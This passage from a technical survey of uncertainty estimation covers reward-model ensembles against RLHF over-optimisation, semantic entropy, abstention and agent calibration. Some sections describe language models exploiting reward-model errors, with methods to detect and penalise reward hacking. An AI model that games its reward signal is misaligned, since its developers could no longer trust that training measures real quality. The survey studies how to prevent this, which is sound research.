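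Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Three scores of 9 could come from accurate models judging an excellent answer, or from models that all overrate a bad one by the same amount. Telling these cases apart requires either further assumptions about the errors or outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a test that checks the answer.

In a test with real models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones. The estimate is uncertain because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge. Random noise in that judge would look like an error shared by all four, and any mistake it shared with them would go undetected.

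They also used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems with known solutions. Choosing by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and choosing by the minimum or the variance penalty did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Combining the five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often on average than using a single judge, and overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the test had little power to detect differences between the rules.

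### The sign and size of the variance term

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the three rules are special cases of one formula. It starts from a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards, with probabilities, instead of one number. An ensemble is a simple example if each member's score counts as equally likely. Training then requires choosing a single number, the effective reward, for each answer.

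Their Bayesian reading treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal and averages it over the possible rewards. Their robust reading imagines an adversary who replaces the believed distribution with a worse one, but pays more the further it moves. The effective rewards are

$$\tilde r_{\text{Bayes}}=\beta\log\mathbb E\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr],\qquad \tilde r_{\text{robust}}=-\beta\log\mathbb E\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

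If the possible rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, these become

$$\tilde r_{\text{Bayes}}=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},\qquad \tilde r_{\text{robust}}=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta=5$, answer B's scores of 6, 5 and −2 give an effective reward of 4.02 under the Bayesian reading and 1.64 under the robust one. Answer A gets 2 under both, so B ranks higher under the Bayesian reading and A ranks higher under the robust one. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a penalty. The minus sign comes from choosing to guard against the reward model being wrong in the worst direction, which is sensible when training steers the policy toward the reward model's errors.

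The robust formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. The variance penalty is its Gaussian version, with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. This version can be too pessimistic when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.5$ it gives B a reward of −9.7, far below any member's score, while the exact formula gives −1.5.

Hahami and colleagues propose $1/(2\beta)$ as a default multiplier, so that engineers have one less setting to tune. With the KL penalty that Coste and colleagues used, $\beta = 0.01$, the default would be 50. Their best multiplier for best-of-n sampling was 0.5. The comparison is loose because best-of-n has no KL penalty, but a hundredfold difference is a good reason to test the default before relying on it. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and they note that the KL penalty and the protection against reward errors need not have the same strength.

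Some distributional reward models estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Hahami and colleagues describe models that place a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, much like the last-layer Laplace approximation, and produce a mean and variance in one run. Other models learn several quantiles of the reward, so that training can optimise a low quantile instead of the average. All of them need calibrated uncertainty, but ordinary preference labels make this harder to learn because a 51% preference and a 99% preference can produce the same label.

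### Keeping uncertain answers near the starting model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and multiply each answer's KL penalty by the variance of its reward. The optimal language model then has the form

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right).$$

If $\beta=1$ and two answers both have a reward of 3, but with variances of 1 and 4, the formula multiplies the first answer's probability by about 20 and the second's by about 2 before rescaling. An uncertain reward therefore has less influence on the model, whether the reward is high or low.

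Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with this method and 80 times with ordinary reinforcement learning. Ten reward models supplied the mean and variance, and a larger reward model judged the results. The average final reward was about the same, at 0.34 with the method and 0.31 without it. But only 5% of runs with the method ended with a lower reward than the starting model, compared with 29% without it, because the results varied much less between runs.

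In six further comparisons, the share of runs that ended below the starting model also fell, with drops ranging from 29% to 24% at the smallest to 36% to 7% at the largest. Other language models supplied the rewards as ranges of plausible scores. Training used random scores from within each range, and the evaluation treated the midpoint as the truth. This design made the errors average zero, so the comparisons provide no evidence about shared errors.

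### Cheaper alternatives to a full ensemble

A full ensemble requires storing and running several reward models throughout training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a single reward model with three output layers that share all the earlier layers. This reduced over-optimisation compared with one ordinary reward model, but because the outputs share so many layers, they are more likely to make the same mistakes than separate models would be.

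Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose SignCert-PO, which needs only one finished reward model. Their training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move an answer from one side of the average to the other:

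$$\Delta_j=\frac{|r_j-\bar r|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

Here $r_j$ is the answer's reward, $h_j$ its features in the reward model, and $\bar r$ and $\bar h$ the group averages. The method multiplies the answer's effect on training by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, an answer with $\Delta_j=0.5$ keeps 80% of its effect, one with $\Delta_j=0.1$ has no effect, and one with a smaller $\Delta_j$ has the opposite effect.

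Ono and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with the variance penalty from an ensemble of three. The table gives the percentage of answers that a stronger model preferred to a reference answer.

| Task and language model | Ordinary training | Ensemble variance penalty | SignCert-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
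| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The variance penalty did worse than ordinary training on all four summary tests and better on both instruction tests. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar. This probably put the ensemble at a disadvantage, although larger members did not help on the Pythia 1B summaries. Several of the ensemble results come from a single run. The comparison still shows that an ensemble penalty can make training worse, which Coste and colleagues had not seen in their own tests.

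SignCert-PO can also miss flaws in the reward model. If a reward model strongly prefers long answers, a small change to its last layer will not reverse that preference, so the method treats the preference as reliable. When the KL penalty was only 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

Penalising distance from familiar answers might catch some errors that disagreement misses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to keep only the information that helps predict preferences, then penalises answers whose internal features are far from those of the starting model's answers. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers. GPT-4 labelled which answers were exploitative, so the finding depends on the accuracy of those labels. A distance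 penalty could lower the reward of answer C even when every reward model gives it a 9, but it could also penalise a good answer of an unfamiliar kind. The method requires a specially trained reward model, so a team can't simply add it to an existing one.

### C-GRPO: using uncertainty to save computation

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty from conformal prediction during training to set how many answers the language model generates for each problem. There is no learned reward to penalise, because the rewards come from a program that checks maths answers or runs code.

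Ordinary GRPO samples the same number of answers for each problem, 32 in the main comparison. For maths and science, C-GRPO starts with two answers and forms a conformal prediction set from how often each final answer occurs. If the set contains only one answer, it stops sampling. Otherwise it continues to 4, 8, 16 and at most 32 answers. C-GRPO calculates its thresholds from 200 problems with known answers and recalculates them every 50 training steps as the language model changes.

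On six benchmarks, C-GRPO generated 49% to 70% fewer training answers than GRPO, which generated 32 per problem. Accuracy was equal or slightly higher, but the differences were within the noise. A test with three runs per method and a stronger maths model gives better evidence that adapting the number of answers matters. C-GRPO averaged 5.8 answers per problem and reached 88.9% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for a fixed 32 and 86.1% for a fixed 8. These counts exclude answers generated for calibration. Calibration took 6.6% of the total time when Fayyazi and colleagues ran it in large batches, but 36% to 47% in a short test of the released code.

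The conformal guarantee is weak in these experiments. For one maths benchmark, the method initially allowed a 12% chance of stopping at a wrong answer for each group size. With five possible sizes, the proven limit on the total chance is 60%, and this limit holds only if the language model is fixed and the calibration problems are fresh. A stricter version divides the allowance among the sizes, but the reported results do not use it. Stopping at a wrong answer does limited damage because the checking program still gives that answer no reward, but training may miss a correct answer that further attempts would have found.

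## Uncertainty add-ons for language models and agents

During training, uncertainty can change what a language model learns. Once people use the finished model, the question is again whether a particular answer is right. An image classifier has one output per class, so its top probability is at least a starting point. A language model has no such list of possible answers. It writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of that exact wording, which can be very different from the probability of the meaning. Asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, a model might give these probabilities:

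| Answer | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| George Eliot | 40% |
| It was George Eliot | 30% |
| Mary Ann Evans | 15% |
| Charlotte Brontë | 15% |

Mary Ann Evans was George Eliot's real name, so answers using either name identify the right author. The model gives these answers a total probability of 85%, even though its most likely wording has only 40%.

Many commercial interfaces also return only text, without these probabilities, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* notes.

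### Signals and the access they need

| Signal | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few more tokens |
| Agreement among samples | Text | Several more answers, and comparing them |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model's provider | Almost none |
| Probe | Internal activations | Almost none, after training the probe |

The simplest add-on is a prompt for the model to state its confidence in an answer. The engineer can request reasoning followed by a number, or several candidate answers with a probability for each. One version, verbalized probability distribution (VPD), adds "none of the above" to the candidates and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. The model generates its stated confidence as text, so it may reflect a learned way of speaking rather than the chance of being right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM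 Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on human preferences can make stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident.

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, but they penalise long answers. Twenty tokens with a probability of 95% each give the whole answer a probability of 36%. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes this penalty, but the average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In a 20-token sentence with one name at 50% and 19 routine tokens at 99%, the average is the same as if every token had a probability of about 96%.

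Measuring agreement among samples requires asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. SelfCheckGPT measures how strongly the other samples contradict the answer the user will see. Another method, Deg, measures how strongly the samples support each other, averaged over all pairs.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. The version that needs only text has four steps:

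1. Sample $M$ answers to the same question.
2. For every pair, use an entailment model to check whether each answer implies the other. An entailment model is a smaller language model that judges whether one text follows from another.
3. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
4. Compute the share $p_k$ of answers in each group, and take the entropy over the groups:

$$U=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

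Suppose ten samples contain seven that name George Eliot, two that name Charlotte Brontë and one that names Jane Austen. Then

$$U=-(0.7\ln0.7+0.2\ln0.2+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.80.$$

The score is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) because the formula uses natural logarithms. With ten samples, it ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to 2.30, when they all differ.

The score depends on the entailment model. If three of the seven correct answers are "Mary Ann Evans" and the entailment model doesn't match that name to George Eliot, the groups become 4, 3, 2 and 1. The entropy rises to 1.28 although the language model's uncertainty about the author has not increased.

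If all ten samples wrongly name Charlotte Brontë, they form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. More samples would not help, because they come from the same weights and repeat the same mistake, much as the members of an ensemble can share an error. Semantic entropy can therefore catch errors when the model's answers vary, but not when it consistently gives the same wrong answer.

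Another limitation is that each question gets a single entropy, whichever answer the user sees. In the 7–2–1 example, the entropy is 0.80 for both "George Eliot" and "Jane Austen". SelfCheckGPT would give those two answers different scores.

Generating the samples takes the most computation. With ten samples, the system usually writes eleven answers instead of one, because it generates the answer for the user separately. Ten answers also form 45 pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 runs of the entailment model. The system can generate the samples in parallel, which limits the delay but not the total computation.

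### Probes that replace the sampling

A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that makes a prediction from a language model's internal activations. To build one for semantic entropy, an engineer runs the full semantic entropy procedure on many questions and records the activations for each. The probe then learns to predict whether the entropy is high or low. For a new question, the probe needs only the activations from a single pass through the language model.

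Training this kind of probe doesn't require reference answers, because the sampled entropies serve as labels. For the same reason, the probe learns to predict low uncertainty when the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. A probe trained on whether answers are correct could do better in those cases if the activations differ between correct and incorrect answers, but someone has to label the answers. Either probe may fail on subjects unlike those in its training questions.

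A model's activations can contain information that is missing from its output probabilities. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which small probes distinguished questions that no model could answer from questions that a larger model could answer. Passing a question to a larger model helps only with the second kind.

### How well black-box methods work

In June 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compared 24 methods that use only text, testing them on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of the tests used open questions: general knowledge (TriviaQA), questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA) and questions within a conversation (CoQA). Each test had 500 questions, and sampling-based methods generally used five samples. A larger model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the answers were right.

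The table gives averages over the three tests and four models.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning, then stated confidence | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| VPD, one answer | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| VPD, averaged over samples | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| Debate between several agents (Collab) | 0.787 | 0.161 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Deg | 0.782 | 0.135 |
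| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Agreement between chains of reasoning (COTA) | 0.698 | 0.283 |

SteerConf asks the same question with several prompts that push the model to be more or less confident, and lowers the score if the answer or the stated confidence changes. DiNCo compares the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in rival answers, then adds a measure of agreement among samples. The best methods therefore combine stated confidence with repeated questioning or sampling. VPD with sampling ranked errors almost as well as SteerConf and was much better calibrated.

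The small number of samples probably made semantic entropy perform worse. Five answers can form groups in only seven ways (5, 4+1, 3+2 and so on), so the score can take only seven values and many questions tie. Deg uses the same entailment model but keeps its graded judgements instead of forming groups. The evaluators set aside 50 questions per test to convert the scores from semantic entropy and similar methods into probabilities, so the calibration results for these methods also depend on that conversion.

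The best method depended on the task. VPD with sampling did best on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, SteerConf ranked errors best and VPD with sampling was best calibrated. On CoQA, DiNCo ranked errors best, and the best calibrated method was one that lists candidate answers without requiring their probabilities to add up to 1. On the fourth test, TruthfulQA, which has multiple-choice questions, methods that use the list of options had an advantage.

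Sampling helped most where models were overconfident. Qwen3-4B answered only 26% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.64. VPD with sampling cut this to 0.08. But sampling made calibration worse for GPT-5-mini on CoQA, where the model was right about 96% of the time and already well calibrated. A few stray samples lowered its average confidence in correct answers, which raised the ECE from 0.01 to 0.11. SteerConf did even worse there, with an ECE of 0.44, probably because GPT-5-mini reacted too strongly to the prompt designed to elicit the least confidence.

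Which of two methods works better can also depend on the model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked Qwen3-4B's errors better than a single stated confidence did (0.81 against 0.74). For GPT-5-mini, the single stated confidence was better (0.79 against 0.71), even though it needed no extra samples. An engineer should test a few methods on the model and task in question, starting with those that need the least compute.

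*The Origins of Stochasticity*, also from June 2026, tested 21 methods, including some that need access to the model's internals. Besides TriviaQA, it used school maths problems and programming tasks. Deg and EigV, a related measure of agreement, did best overall, but results again varied by task. Larger models had lower uncertainty scores with nearly every method, so a rejection threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for its successor.

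### Semantic entropy as a training signal

Some researchers use semantic entropy to decide how much a language model should learn from each question. They start from GRPO and weaken its update when the model's sampled answers to a question disagree. Zhang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) that this can remove some of the most useful questions from training.

Their main objection is that the entropy ignores the rewards. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, as four imaginary groups of ten answers show:

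| Sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Can GRPO learn from the group? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 right | 0 | No |
| 5 right, 5 with the same wrong answer | 0.69 | Yes |
| 5 right, 5 with different wrong answers | 1.50 | Yes |
| 10 with different wrong answers | 2.30 | No |

A rule that skips questions with entropy above 1 would correctly drop the last group, but would also drop the third. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch the calibration gap.

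They also object that the entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so a small slip at the end of a correct argument counts as much as a completely mistaken approach, even though the two should change the model's weights in very different ways. On two question-answering datasets, measures based on the distance between answers' meanings tracked the variance of the training updates better than entropy did, most clearly on one of them. Their method, GCPO, combines such a distance with the spread of the rewards, and they report that it consistently improved training on question answering and maths. These findings are not evidence against using semantic entropy to reject answers from a finished model.

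### Learning to abstain or rejecting afterwards

Engineers can make a system that answers factual questions abstain either by training the language model to say "I don't know" or by letting it answer everything and rejecting answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold is easy to change later, whereas a model trained to abstain has a roughly fixed answer rate.

This makes the two approaches hard to compare. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right may not be better at abstaining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, because the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compare error rates at the same answer rate $c$. They split the error rate into parts:

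$$\text{error rate}=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system withholds answers to 30 questions, including 25 of those 40. That leaves 15 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 21%. If training also corrects five of the remaining errors, the rate falls to 14%, but the system is no better at choosing when to abstain.

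Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in TruthRL, which trains a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Across three language models and three sets of factual questions, the original model had answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer incorrectly. When the original model's answers were instead rejected by token probability, only 59.5% of the rejected answers were wrong, compared with 84.6% when they were rejected by semantic entropy. TruthRL still had a lower average error rate because its training also improved its answers.

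Their alternative, TAPS, trains the language model only to answer correctly, then rejects doubtful answers using a separate confidence score. Because TAPS retrains the base model, only its rejection step is an add-on. With a probe that predicts correctness, TAPS modestly outperformed TruthRL. Its average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower at the same answer rate, and it won 17 of the 27 comparisons. It beat two other abstention-training methods by 8.1 and 9.4 points. Most of its gain over rejecting doubtful answers from the original model came from the accuracy training, which lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons.

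Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less informative. A probe refitted to the trained model largely kept its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A team that updates its language model should therefore also refit the add-on, even if the new model is more accurate.

### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as searching for documents, running a program or sending an email. Each step depends on what came before. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, its confidence is 98% at every step, and it is perfectly calibrated, so 2% of these steps fail. If a single failure ruins the task, the share of successful runs depends on how the failures fall:

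- If failures are independent, $0.98^{50}$ or about 36% of runs succeed.
- If all the failures fall in the same 2% of runs, 98% succeed.
- If every run contains exactly one failure, none succeed.

Calibration at each step is the same in all three cases. The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{success})=\prod_{t=1}^{50}P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds}\mid\text{all earlier steps succeeded}).$$

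When all the failures fall in the same runs, the probability that a step succeeds, given that all earlier steps did, is 98% for the first step and 100% for each later one. An agent's confidence in its next action does not give these probabilities, partly because the agent may not have detected an earlier mistake.

Lin and colleagues measured the difference on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. A planning program with full knowledge of the simulation checked whether each action moved the agent further from its goal. For the language model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would complete those steps without moving further from the goal, but 62% did. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

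Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can also err in the opposite direction and come out too high, because small amounts of overconfidence compound. Lin and colleagues joined four unrelated questions into a chain and multiplied the confidence in each answer. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where the errors were measurably dependent, overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the dependence.

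Real agents can also recover from a failed step, which the multiplication ignores. A more direct method is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed, then compare its forecasts with the outcomes.

### Late overconfidence in long runs

Lin and colleagues collected such forecasts from four language models. Two answered HotpotQA questions by looking up articles, taking at most six steps, and the other two worked on ALFWorld, taking at most 50 steps. The gaps in the table are the average forecast minus the actual success rate among runs that reached those steps, in percentage points.

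| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, although the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on only 13 late steps. Gemini was the only frontier model in the study, so the study provides no evidence about frontier models on long tasks.

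Pooling all the steps can hide this pattern. For Qwen2.5-32B, the pooled calibration error was 0.125, which combines underconfidence at the start with much larger overconfidence at the end. A standard recalibration method cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Reporting the gap separately for early and late steps makes the remaining overconfidence visible.

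The agents' forecasts were also compared with a simple baseline that predicted success from the step number alone. On ALFWorld, the baseline ranked successful runs above failing ones with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.533 for the agent's forecasts. The step number is informative because successful runs end early, so an agent still working at step 45 has probably gone wrong. On HotpotQA, where runs are short, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did but were much worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B, there was no clear difference.

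For Llama-3.1-8B, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so they tended to be higher for runs that were going to fail. Recalibration reduced their calibration error to less than 0.001, but only by replacing them with an almost constant forecast of 11%, which is useless for deciding which runs to stop.

A warning also has to come early enough to help. On ALFWorld, the first wrong action came on average about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models were, by their own statements, about 85% confident in that action on average. In about 60% of the runs with a wrong action, the agent later got back to where it had been, but no more than 10% of these runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their remaining steps undoing the effects of their mistakes.

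The value of stopping an agent depends on its next action as well as its chance of failure. Sending an email to the wrong person is much harder to reverse than opening the wrong file. Chow's rule doesn't capture this difference because it assigns a single fixed penalty to abstaining. The best response also depends on why the agent is uncertain. It should ask the user if the request is ambiguous and look up any fact it lacks.

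### ReDAct: passing uncertain steps to a larger model

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, use uncertainty to decide which of two language models takes each step. A small, cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The uncertainty score is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the proposed action:

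$$u=-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i.$$

Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as right or wrong. The score had an AUROC of 0.68 when calculated from the action and 0.62 when calculated from the reasoning. They then used 100 runs of the small model to set a threshold that would result in about five calls to the larger model per run. Setting the threshold requires no labels, but the add-on does need token probabilities.

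The table shows results on 400 ALFWorld tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. Random deferral also had a target of five calls per run, but it picked the steps at random.

| System | Tasks completed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Random deferral | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Deferral by uncertainty | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | about $45 |

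With about 15% of the steps passed to the large model, the combination matched the large model at little more than a third of the cost. But deferring steps at random gave about 70% of the improvement over the small model. Using uncertainty to choose the steps added 3.8 points, which is not much larger than the statistical error in the success rates. On MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, deferral by uncertainty raised the success rate from 85.5% to 95.0%, compared with 93.0% for random deferral and 99.0% for the large model alone.

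On ALFWorld, most of the calls to the large model came late in the run, when the small model was already doing badly. These calls cost more because the prompt contains the whole history, and they may come too late to save the task. The step number predicted failure well in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, so a rule that calls the large model after a set number of steps might do as well as the uncertainty score. Piatrashyn and colleagues did not test such a rule.

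## How add-ons compare with built-in uncertainty

The add-ons described so far work with models designed only to give answers. A team that has not yet trained its model can instead choose a design whose normal output includes uncertainty. This choice fixes parts of the architecture or the loss, and changing either later usually means retraining.

### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training keeps one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over weights. Before training, the engineer chooses a prior $p(w)$, which expresses how plausible each set of weights $w$ is before any data come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$ to give the posterior, and the network predicts by averaging over it:

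$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w),\qquad p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

If several sets of weights fit the data equally well but give different predictions for a new input, the averaged prediction is spread out. More data narrows the posterior and makes these predictions differ less.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q$, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight, and training minimises

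$$-\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\log p(D\mid w)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Each weight needs a mean and a width, so the number of trained values doubles. To make a prediction, the engineer draws several sets of weights from $q$ and averages the model's outputs.

Variational inference tends to settle on one solution. Suppose the posterior for a single weight has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian fitted only to the peak at 2 has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the posterior. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both peaks, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, has a divergence of about 78, because it puts most of its probability where the posterior has almost none. Training therefore fits the Gaussian to one peak and leaves out the other. Gillis and Trappenberg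 give this as the leading explanation for why variational networks understate epistemic uncertainty.

Sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo move through weight space and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so they don't have to assume that the posterior has a simple shape. With enough time, their samples approach the true posterior, but this can take far too long for a large network.

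Gibson and colleagues could use sampling because their test network had only one hidden layer of ten units, or 31 weights. They trained it on noisy points from a sine curve, then checked how often each method's 90% band contained the true curve inside and outside the training range. The last column gives the time needed to produce the uncertainty estimates after training the base model.

| Method | Coverage inside | Coverage outside | Extra time |
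| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled Bayesian network | 82% | 96% | 19.1 s |
| Ribbon | 90% | 86% | 0.03 s |
| Last fit plus Laplace | 75% | 75% | 0.01 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88% | 0% | 0.4 s |
| Deep ensemble | 18% | 37% | 2.1 s |

The sampled network was the only one to reach 90% outside the training range, but it took almost 600 times as long as Ribbon, the add-on that Gibson and colleagues propose. They warn that the ensemble's result doesn't show that ensembles fail in general, because such a small network limits how much the curves from different random starts can differ.

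### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts from similarity to the training examples. The engineer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, and a noise level $\sigma_n^2$. The epistemic variance at a new input $x$ is

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\bigl[K+\sigma_n^2 I\bigr]^{-1}k(X,x),$$

where $X$ is the set of training inputs and $K$ holds the similarities between them. With one noise-free training example and the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is distance, the variance is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. The warning therefore follows directly from the kernel, and a kernel with a poor notion of similarity gives poor warnings.

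Doubling the number of examples multiplies the computation for an exact Gaussian process by about eight, and a million examples would give the kernel matrix $K$ a trillion entries. Engineers usually summarise the data with a smaller set of learned reference points, called inducing points. For images, pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, because moving a photograph slightly to one side changes many pixels. In deep kernel learning, a neural network first turns each input into features, and the Gaussian process compares the features instead of the pixels.

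The network and the Gaussian process then learn together, which brings back the problem that the network may give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* that the variance will not rise when this happens.

### SNGP and variational last layers

SNGP tries to prevent this by limiting how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Many networks have residual layers, which add a computed change $f(h)$ to their input $h$. If $f$ multiplies distances by at most $c<1$, the layer's outputs for two inputs are between $1-c$ and $1+c$ times as far apart as the inputs, so different inputs can't produce the same output. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten layers with $c=0.5$ could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

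Before training, the engineer sets the limit $c$ and the kernel of the approximate Gaussian process in the last layer. A tight limit keeps inputs apart but makes it harder for the network to ignore irrelevant differences. Gillis and Trappenberg report that SNGP matches a deep ensemble's calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs with close to the compute of one run per input. They also cite Postels and colleagues' warning that single-run methods of this kind are sensitive to architecture and training choices. TRUECAM's mixed results with different base models are one example.

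A variational last layer is a smaller change. Only the last layer learns a Gaussian distribution over its weights during training, and the earlier layers stay ordinary. The engineer must choose the last layer's prior and noise model in advance. A formula gives the prediction averaged over the distribution in one run of the network. The last-layer Laplace approximation produces a similar distribution after training, so the main difference is that a variational last layer can influence the features the earlier layers learn. Neither method measures uncertainty about those features.

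### Credal models

A credal model returns a set of probability distributions instead of one. For a fair coin with many recorded flips, it might give heads a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For someone who speaks no Swahili, the probability that "kichwa" means head could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A wider interval means more epistemic uncertainty.

The usual way to build such a set is to take the lowest and highest probability that several networks give each class. If three networks give "malignant" 10%, 30% and 60%, the interval runs from 10% to 60%. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that random starts alone are a weak source of differences between networks. Their method, CreDRO, also trains each network on a different share of each batch, choosing the examples with the highest loss. The shares range from half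 the batch to all of it. With five networks, they are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%.

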